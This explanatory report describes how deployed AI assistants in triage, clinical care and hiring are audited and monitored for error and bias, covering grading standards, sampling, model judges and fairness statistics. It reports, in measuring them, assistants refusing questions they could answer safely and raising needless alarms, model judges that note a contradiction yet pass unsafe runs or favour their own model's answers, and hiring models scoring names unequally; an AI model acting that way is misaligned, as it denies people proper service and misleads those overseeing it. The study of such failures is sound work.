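# Checking deployed AI assistants for error and bias in high-stakes use

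## Deployed assistants, audits and monitoring

Hospitals, employers, lenders and public bodies now use assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Some of these assistants only summarise documents. Others help decide who sees a doctor today, who gets an interview or whose claim an official reads first, and a wrong or unequal answer can harm someone's health or livelihood. Once an assistant is deployed and real cases depend on it, checking it means measuring how often it is wrong and whether it treats some groups of people worse than others.

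### A triage aid for nurses in India

Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp service for families in India, most of whom are expecting a baby or have a newborn. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month. Their most urgent task is triage, which here means identifying messages from people who need to see a doctor in person immediately. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant that helps them. The assistant's current version went live in June 2026.

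Suppose a woman types "bachcha move nahi kar raha", half Hindi and half English, for "the baby is not moving". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, translates the message into English. A language model then matches her words against a list written by Noora Health's clinicians, which maps 745 ways of describing a complaint to 184 standard symptoms, and notes any context she gives, such as the month of pregnancy. An ordinary program then applies the clinicians' rules, which count reduced movement of the baby as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. The nurse sees the flag, can overrule it, and makes the decision, and the assistant never writes to the patient.

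### The layers of an assistant

The assistant is everything in that chain, including the language model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared definitions from academic papers, laws and technical standards, and proposed using training to distinguish the model from the wider system. They define the model as its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the architecture that uses them. The instructions, databases and screens around it belong to the system. Lin (2026) describes a similar set of parts in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

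| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Turn the input into probabilities for the next word | The company that makes the model, or whoever runs a downloaded copy |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions that accompany every case | The organisation using the assistant, or its software supplier |
| Document search | Finds guidelines or records and adds them to the model's input | The organisation using the assistant |
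| Filters | Block or replace certain inputs and outputs | Either side, often both |
| Tools | Do work outside the model, as Noora Health's rule program does | The organisation using the assistant |
| Memory | Keeps earlier conversation or a stored profile, such as a due date | The organisation using the assistant, or its software supplier |
| Interface | Shows the answer and takes corrections | The organisation using the assistant, or its software supplier |

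The provider is the company that makes or serves the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the assistant on real cases. In India, Google is the provider and Noora Health is the deployer. In Nairobi, the provider is OpenAI and the deployer is Penda Health, a chain of clinics. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that red alerts at first went off too often over gaps in the patient's history. Penda fixed this mainly by rewriting the prompt, with no change to OpenAI's model. Some deployers also control the model's weights. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs a downloadable model, Qwen3-235B, on its own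 premises.

European law uses "provider" and "deployer" differently. Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, "provider" also covers an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A hospital that builds an assistant on a purchased model can therefore be both a provider and a deployer.

Two of Noora Health's errors show why a check has to cover the whole assistant, since a test of Gemini, the underlying model, could have found only one of them. In the error such a test would have missed, a message reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. Gemini correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the assistant missed the emergency because the relevant rule applied only to patients enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and she was enrolled under general health. In the other, a message asked what to do if an unborn baby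 had swelling on the lungs, and Gemini mistook this for breathlessness in the mother and set off a false alarm. Clinicians can fix the missed emergency by widening the rule, but engineers have to fix the false alarm.

An assistant's usefulness also depends on the people who work with it. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial in which GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points above doctors who used conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points above that group, a difference that chance could explain. Lin concludes that evaluators should test the assistant as deployed, with its prompts, tools and workflow.

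### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when a wrong answer can do someone serious harm, especially harm that is hard to undo. The stakes depend on how a model is used, since the same Gemini that reads messages about bleeding could also suggest recipes. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" roughly shows the range of harms, which includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Such breaches can occur in hiring and lending, where discrimination can shut a person out of work or credit.

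Missing an emergency delays care that might save a life, but too much caution can also cause harm. A needless referral frightens a family and sends one more patient to an overloaded public hospital.

A human decision-maker reduces the risk from an assistant's errors only to the extent that they catch them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an assistant in sixteen Kenyan clinics. Its guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those encounters. Follow-up found no patients injured by the assistant's advice. In some places the human check now comes later in the process. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the North Carolina institute is extending an AI voice agent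 on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. In the pilot, the share of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds.

### Why answers vary, and how to count errors

The same assistant can give different answers to the same question. A language model computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If "go" has a probability of 70% and "wait" has 20%, about one answer in five will continue with "wait", and the words after it will depend on that choice. Raising a setting called temperature gives less likely words a better chance of being picked, and lowering it does the opposite. The software can also pick the most likely word every time.

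Noora Health's design confines the model's randomness to reading the message, because the rules always give the same verdict on the same symptoms and context. If an assistant leaves the whole judgement to the model, the verdict can vary even when the symptoms and context are read the same way. When the team ran one configuration of its system three times over the same messages, it caught between 86.1% and 87.0% of emergencies each time.

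Counting errors requires ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge each output. Two of Noora Health's clinicians independently labelled 769 real messages. They agreed on 83% of them, and the senior clinician's label settled the others, so even the "correct" answers rest partly on one person's judgement. The final test used 427 of these messages, 147 of them emergencies. A miss is an emergency that the assistant fails to flag, and a false alarm is a routine message that it flags. Worked back from the rates that Jagga and colleagues publish, the counts for the old and new versions are these:

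| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 147 emergencies | 64 (44%) | 28 (19%) |
| False alarms, out of 280 routine messages | 44 (16%) | 73 (26%) |
| All errors, out of 427 messages | 108 (25%) | 101 (24%) |

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. The new version missed fewer than half as many emergencies as the old one but raised more false alarms, so the overall error rate barely changed. Both versions ran on the same model, so the gain came from the layers around it, mainly the written rules.

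The miss rate of 19% comes from 147 emergencies, and another 147 would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty, using a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Noora Health's team drew 10,000 new samples at random from its own test messages, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score each time. The resulting interval for the miss rate runs from 13% to 26%. Intervals are much wider for small groups. The test held only 11 emergencies in Punjabi, and the interval for the share caught runs from 45% to 100%, which is too wide to show whether the service is good or dangerous in that language.

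Even a perfect test score leaves uncertainty about the true error rate. Bruce (2026) reports in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested six models on 1,303 patient messages, and OpenAI's GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones. If the true miss rate were 2.2%, about one such test in twenty would still show no misses. The result is therefore consistent with missing one urgent message in fifty, and a large hospital group would receive enough urgent messages for such misses to occur.

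### Testing before release, audits and monitoring

Noora Health's 427 messages served as a test before release. Such a test has the advantage of known answers, but its cases may not resemble those that come later. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared language models with physicians on triage, found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways. It warns that a good score on its benchmark would not show that a model is ready for use.

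An audit is a planned test against a stated standard, done at one time and reported to someone. Penda Health audited its assistant, AI Consult, in the first months of use. Its quality team drew 100 cases at random and scored the assistant's response in each from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and could not judge one case because it had too little documentation. None of the 99 scored responses was rated harmful. This was reassuring enough to justify continuing, but it is compatible with a true rate of harmful responses of up to about 3%, and the scorers worked for Penda itself. Penda rebuilt the assistant in January 2025, so the audit covers a version that its clinicians no longer use.

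*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as "any type of measurement" of a post-deployment system and the components that interact with it directly. A system is "post-deployment" once it is in "at least partial working operation", which would include a pilot on one ward. Monitoring may be continuous, but read literally, the definition also covers a single audit of a live system. The narrower everyday sense, repeated measurement during use, is more helpful, because a deployer who knows that an assistant met its standard in March still needs to know whether it does in September.

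Noora Health uses nurses' corrections to monitor its assistant for errors. The current version has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them, and nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. In the test before release, 38% of flags were false. Live messages are probably easier on average, since the assistant wrongly flagged 26% of routine messages in the test but has flagged only 18.7% of all messages, including emergencies, in live use. Nurses in a hurry may also leave some false alarms unmarked. Missed emergencies are even harder to detect, because there is no correction when both the assistant and the nurse overlook one. Jagga and colleagues report no rise in missed emergencies, but they call the nurses' corrections a noisy signal and plan to check them. Yuksel found a related weakness at the European hospital, where staff sent less feedback once the assistant had become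 routine.

Korom and colleagues tested whether patients get better care when clinicians have AI Consult, which can't be determined by auditing outputs or counting corrections. They compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Independent physicians reviewed records from both groups and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

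Each party has different information. A provider can test its model before release and may see how many customers use it, but it seldom learns what was actually wrong with a given patient. The deployer has the cases, sometimes the outcomes, and an interest in good results. An outside auditor is more independent but needs access, which can be hard to get. Noora Health's agreements with its government partners, for example, forbid it to send patient data to commercial labelling firms, and similar terms could keep an auditor out. Regulators can act directly or through others. The AI Act provides for national market surveillance authorities and for conformity assessment bodies, which carry out third-party testing, certification and inspection. Rao and colleagues still list "who monitors?" among the field's open questions.

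How much anyone can rely on such checks depends on three further questions. The first is how organisations look for error and bias in live use, and what their methods can detect. The second is whether more capable models make the checks unnecessary. The third is whether an audit's findings still hold after the provider changes the model offered under the same name or the testers replace their questions.

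## What counts as an error, and how its rate is estimated

Noora Health could define an error simply, because each message either described an emergency or did not. But most assistants write free text, and one answer can be wrong in several ways at once. Anyone estimating such an assistant's error rate first has to write down what counts as an error.

### Kinds of error

| Kind of error | What counts |
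|---|---|
| False statement | The answer contradicts the facts, or asserts something that nobody said or recorded |
| Omission | The answer leaves out something its reader needs in order to act well |
| Unsafe advice | Following the answer would expose someone to avoidable harm |
| Unwarranted refusal | The assistant declines a question that it could have answered safely |
| Overconfidence | The answer treats as settled something that the evidence leaves open |
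| Wrong patient | The answer would be right for a different person |

Real output often fits more than one row. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial AI scribes. These tools draft a clinical note from what the doctor and patient say. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. This statement is false and also unsafe, because a doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Counting the share of notes with at least one error avoids having to decide whether this is one error or two.

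Omissions are harder to define, because a good note is short. In another consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but left out the diagnosis. Most clinicians would want that corrected, but they may disagree about a fact that is recorded under a different heading, where a hurried reader could overlook it.

Whether a refusal is an error depends on what the assistant is for. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Physicians marked it wrong when it could not answer a question about recovery or sent a patient to emergency care unnecessarily. A question about insurance was outside its scope, so it was supposed to decline, and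 answering counted as an error.

An answer can be overconfident and still turn out to be true. Suppose a doctor says "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note records a contusion as a definite diagnosis. A later scan might confirm the contusion, but the note still misstated what the doctor knew. Graders should compare an answer's wording with the evidence available at the time.

An answer can look correct even when the assistant has used the wrong patient's record. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs of AI agents working in a simulated health record and planted one error in each copy. In 60 copies the error was another patient's record number, and in half of those the agent's final answer stayed the same. A subtler error is giving standard advice that suits most people but not this patient, such as recommending ibuprofen to someone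 with kidney disease. Ghafouri also deleted a required laboratory check from 38 runs but left in the order that depended on it. The order was still right, but only by luck, and the benchmark's own grading program accepted all 38 runs.

Even with agreed categories, the measured error rate can depend mostly on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues had language models propose possible errors in the scribes' 565 notes, then had other model calls try to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31% of notes, and two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 32 of 33 surviving errors. The team then re-reviewed 115 of the notes with a lower bar for counting something as an error, asking whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected. With the same notes and reviewing model, the share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. Neither figure is the true rate, because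 an error rate only has meaning alongside the written standard used to judge errors.

### Why the right answer is often unavailable

In live use, ground truth may arrive late or never. A missed diagnosis can surface weeks later at another hospital. If an employer rejects an applicant or a lender refuses a loan on an assistant's advice, nobody learns how the applicant would have done the job or whether the borrower would have repaid. Rao and colleagues say validated methods for monitoring live systems are still at an early stage.

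Existing records are an imperfect substitute because they contain errors too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An AI scribe that recorded the conversation faithfully would lose marks when scored against these notes.

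That leaves expert review, which is slow and expensive. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) had to pool seven published studies to assemble 9,217 physician scores for *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. A busy assistant can produce that many answers in a week, so experts can grade only a sample.

### Drawing and grading a sample

The simplest sample is a random draw from all conversations in a period, including those that ended in a refusal or that the user abandoned. Its weakness is that it contains few of the conversations where errors do most harm. Suppose an assistant handled 100,000 conversations last month, and a simple rule, such as any mention of bleeding or a drug dose, marks 5,000 of them as high-risk. A random draw of 800 would include only about 40 of these. The deployer can instead draw 400 from each group:

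| | Conversations | Graded | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5,000 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Other | 95,000 | 400 | 8 | 2% |

The sample contains 48 errors in 800 conversations, or 6%. That is far too high for the service as a whole, because high-risk conversations make up half the sample but only 5% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%. The 95% margin of error on this estimate is about 1.3 percentage points, slightly wider than the 1.1 points from a plain random sample of 800, but the margin for high-risk conversations shrinks from about 9 points to 3.

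These margins assume that every conversation is independent, which is not true when the same people return. The 1,285 exchanges in the Mayo Clinic study came from only 112 patients. An assistant that misunderstands one patient's operation may give that patient several wrong answers. Collaco and colleagues calculated their intervals as if the exchanges were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

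At least two experts should grade each answer without seeing the others' grades. At Mayo, two physicians did this, then discussed their disagreements, and a third joined when necessary. The grades from before the discussion matter because they show how much the standard depends on who applies it.

Raw agreement overstates graders' reliability when errors are rare. If two graders each mark 10% of answers as wrong at random, they will agree on 82% of all answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two graders each mark 10% of answers as wrong and agree on 90% of all answers, their kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

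Agreement between physicians often falls in that range. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical test for language models, two physicians graded the same 911 items with a kappa of 0.51. Buckley and colleagues found that physicians agreed with each other on 67% to 95% of scores, depending on the task. Individual graders can be much worse than the average. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases by heart risk, and their kappas against the agreed answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. A deployer that relies on a single grader could by chance hire someone at either extreme. Publishing the error rate under each grader's verdicts, as well as under the settled verdicts, shows readers how much the rate depends on the choice of grader.

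### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose experts review 300 randomly chosen answers and find no severe errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The review therefore rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only rates above about 1%. When a review finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers reviewed. Penda Health's limit of about 3%, from 99 scored responses, follows from the same rule.

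A service like Noora Health's receives more than 50,000 questions a month, so a 1% rate of severe errors would mean more than 500 a month. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reviews with no severe errors.

The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every severe error. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted by researchers. If reviewers catch a third of severe errors, the true rate could be as high as 3% even after 300 clean reviews. Oversampling helps when severe errors can occur only in conversations that the deployer can identify in advance. In the earlier example, 300 clean reviews of high-risk conversations would limit the rate to 1% within that group, so severe errors there would affect at most 0.05% of all traffic. Severe errors elsewhere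 would remain unmeasured.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. It can read every conversation at low cost, which a panel of physicians cannot do, but some of its grades are wrong.

Collaco and colleagues built a judge for the Mayo assistant using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that also powered the assistant. They refined the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions, then ran it with the final instructions on the 1,285 real exchanges that physicians had already graded. It flagged 322 of the 357 wrong answers and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 right ones. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it flags, was 90%, and its specificity, the share of right answers it passes, was 95%.

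The judge flagged 28.9% of answers in total, close to the physicians' 27.8%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. They would not cancel out for an assistant that made fewer errors. If only 3% of answers were wrong, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 8%, and two-thirds of those flags would be false.

Ghafouri's experiment shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. Six downloadable models judged 193 correct runs and 416 copies with a planted error. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's actions and the health record's replies, they flagged only 7% of correct runs and detected most of the planted errors. Misreported clinical values were the hardest errors to detect, and the judges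 caught fewer of them, only about half, when they were also shown the agent's reasoning. In some of the cases they missed, the judge noted the contradiction in its explanation but still passed the run as safe. The one medically trained judge, MedGemma, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. All six models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, which might do better.

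Judges have particular trouble with omissions, which leave no text to examine. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed in a single fact and checked whether a judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight judge designs, judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note helped, but the best version still flagged only 37% of notes with an omission, along with 6% of complete notes.

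Other faults in model judges have more to do with their preferences and standards than with their knowledge. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, asked judges to choose between two German hospital discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the judge, and the reversals favoured the machine-written text. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether an answer expressed enough uncertainty, so such judges would undercount overconfident answers.

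The evidence that judges favour their own model's answers is mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found the tendency in four of five models, while Buckley and colleagues found no systematic pattern in three leading commercial ones. But those three disagreed with each other. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers at 74% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers at 57%. Buckley's team also trained a smaller model on between two and 46 physician-scored cases per task. On three of five tasks, its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded their agreement with each other. A deployer can therefore improve a judge with its own experts' grades, but it needs additional grades to check whether the training worked.

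### Correcting a judge's count

If a deployer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the total even though it cannot tell which individual flags are wrong. The flagged answers consist of wrong answers that the judge caught and right answers that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

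true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 7% of answers. The true rate is (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.75, or about 2.7%. Out of 10,000 answers, 267 are wrong, and the judge flags 213 of them. It also flags 487 of the 9,733 right answers, for a total of 700 flags.

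The corrected rate depends on how accurately the judge's sensitivity and specificity are measured. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the same 7% flag rate would imply a true error rate of zero. An expert check of 200 right answers can't rule this out, because it measures a specificity of 0.95 only to within about 3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. They also examine when the corrected judge gives a better estimate than using the same number of expert grades directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, was accurate enough to do so.

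The correction can mislead a deployer who compares groups if the judge's specificity differs between them. Suppose the assistant is wrong 2.7% of the time for two groups of patients, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 on answers to the first and 0.93 on answers to the second, perhaps because the second group writes in another language. The judge will flag 7% of the first group's answers and about 9% of the second's, so the assistant appears to serve the second group worse even though it is equally accurate for both. Applying the first group's specificity to both widens the apparent gap, giving corrected error rates of 2.7% and 5.3%.

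Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure when comparing two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity values widened the false deficit to 33 points. Estimating those values separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

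A gap in measured accuracy can also come from faulty test material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a judge that seemed 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500. The cause was a length limit that had cut many of the Turkish test answers to a few words, which Ballı discovered only by reading them.

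### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades every conversation, and experts grade a random sample of them. The basic estimate is the error rate from the judge's grades on all conversations, plus the experts' rate on the sample, minus the judge's rate on the sample.

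Suppose the judge flags 7.0% of 100,000 conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 7.4% and the experts find errors in 3.0%. The estimated error rate is 7.0 + (3.0 − 7.4) = 2.6%. The sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged conversations than the full set, so the method lowers the experts' figure.

With this judge, the full adjustment is too large. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80, so it disagrees with the experts on 56 of the 1,000 conversations, nearly twice as many as contain an error, and it adds more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' rate and applies only part of the adjustment, choosing the fraction that makes the estimate most precise. Here the fraction is about 0.3:

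| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 3.0% | ±1.1 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.6% | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 2.9% | ±0.9 points |

In this example, the judge's 100,000 grades are worth about 300 extra expert grades. A more accurate judge's grades would be worth more, and PPI++ gives almost no weight to a useless judge's grades. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that showed with confidence that the first model was better, although its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too high.

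The two approaches fail under different conditions. Lee and colleagues show that basic prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the error rate in the expert-graded sample differs from the rate in the conversations of interest, as it might if the sample is several months old. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works after such a change if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A fresh random sample of expert grades, drawn separately for each group being compared, protects against both problems.

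Neither method helps much with very rare harms. If one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, 1,000 expert-graded answers will include about one such error, too few to estimate how often the judge misses them. Researchers can plant known errors, as Ghafouri did, to get enough cases to test the judge, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those an assistant makes.

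## What counts as bias, and how it is measured

An assistant with a low error rate can still treat some people worse than others. "Bias" can mean at least five such problems, and each has its own formula and needs its own data. In the table, A and B are two groups of people.

| Problem | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different treatment of identical cases | Share of pairs in which only the A version succeeds, minus the share in which only the B version does | Test cases submitted twice, with only the sign of group membership changed |
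| Unequal rates of favourable decisions | One group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, or the difference between the two | Real decisions and each person's group |
| Unequal error rates | Errors divided by chances to make them, for each group | Real decisions, each person's group and ground truth |
| Worse service to some users | Average quality of answers to A, minus average quality of answers to B | The same requests in each dialect or language, with graded answers |
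| Political slant | Average score on one side's requests, minus the average on the mirror-image requests | Matched requests from opposing sides, with graded answers |

For triage, error rates matter more than rates of favourable decisions. If one group has more emergencies, the assistant should flag that group's messages more often, but it should not miss a larger share of that group's emergencies than of other groups'.

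An assistant can serve some people worse than others even when it makes no yes-or-no decision. For example, a mother who writes in a mixture of Hindi and English might get a vaguer answer than one who asks the same thing in standard English. Measuring this difference, like any comparison between groups, requires graders who are equally accurate for both.

To measure political slant, a tester might ask the assistant for the best case for a higher minimum wage and the best case against it, then compare the quality of the answers and the number of refusals. A gap is harder to interpret here than in hiring, because on some questions the evidence favours one side.

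Slant also differs from stereotyping people by their politics. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play characters from different groups in everyday situations. Only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character with another ideology did. The team measures such gaps by the demographic parity difference, the highest group's rate minus the lowest, which is 75 points here.

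### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer's assistant screens 1,200 applicants. It advances 300 of the 1,000 in group A, or 30%, and 46 of the 200 in group B, or 23%. The impact ratio is 0.23 / 0.30, or 0.77.

That is below the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) issued jointly with other federal agencies. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or if a recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

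The four-fifths rule has never been law. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim explain that US courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive and often look at statistical significance instead. In the example, a gap of at least 7 points would arise by chance about one time in twenty even if the assistant's underlying rates were equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.58 to 1.0, and two more successful applicants from group B would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80.

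The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and falls below the threshold, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points, compared with half a point in the first.

Many assistants score candidates, and the employer chooses the cutoff. Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer could pick a cutoff at which both groups pass at similar rates, while the ranking above it still favours one group. If recruiters start at the top of the list, the other group is still at a disadvantage, which the impact ratio doesn't measure.

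### The paired test

The paired test grew out of field experiments on employers. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under typically white or typically Black names. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) reports callback rates of 9.65% for the white-sounding names and 6.45% for the Black-sounding ones. Most employers received four applications, two with each type of name. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) analysed 1,112 openings with four applications each and found a gap of 3.1 percentage points.

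Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran a much larger version at big US companies and published it in 2022. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) describes the design. The researchers sent applications in pairs, randomly chose which one got a distinctively Black name, and recorded whether the employer tried to make contact within 30 days. Because the choice was random, there was no other systematic difference between the two sets of applications, so any gap in contact rates too large to be chance must come from the names.

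Those researchers also had to vary each applicant's schooling and work history. An assistant that keeps no memory between cases allows a cleaner test, because the tester can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name. Suppose a tester does this with 5,000 résumés:

| | B name advances | B name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A name advances** | 1,380 | 120 |
| **A name rejected** | 80 | 3,420 |

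The assistant advances 1,500 of 5,000 résumés under A names and 1,460 under B names, a gap of 40 résumés, or 0.8 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 200 split pairs. In the other 4,800 pairs, both versions get the same decision, so they add equally to both groups' totals.

If names made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the tester would expect about 100 in each direction. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the actual split is from even:

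statistic = (|120 − 80| − 1)² / (120 + 80) = 39² / 200 ≈ 7.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 7.6 or more about 0.6% of the time. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the names had an effect.

The 4,800 matching pairs still affect the size of the gap. Across all 5,000 pairs, the gap is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.4 points. If the same 200 splits came from only 500 pairs, the statistic would be the same but the gap would be 8 points.

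Pairing helps detect small gaps. If the tester had used two unrelated sets of 5,000 résumés, the margin of error would have been about 1.8 points, too large to distinguish a 0.8-point gap from chance.

The names may not have caused all 200 splits, since an assistant's decisions can vary from run to run. Submitting some résumés twice, unchanged, shows how often this happens.

A null result also needs careful reading, because it can hide large differences between individual scores. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) put Indian surnames on résumés for 14 jobs and had four downloadable models score them. Some surnames belonged to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. The researchers found no statistically significant overall link between the type of surname and the scores or shortlisting decisions. Yet one model scored a weakened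 software résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected category, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname is not. For a senior legal job, another model scored Sneha Yadav, also in the protected category, 23 points above Sneha Jha.

The team found these cases by searching the results afterwards. Some large gaps will appear by chance among thousands of scores, and of the gaps found here, some favored one group and some the other. They are worth checking in a new test but do not show discrimination against either group.

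Names can also be too weak a signal of race. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a study of a large résumé experiment, cites earlier research in which people perceived applicants with Black first names as Black 75% of the time, and 82.5% of the time when the surname matched. A language model may also miss the signal, and such misses shrink the measured gap towards zero.

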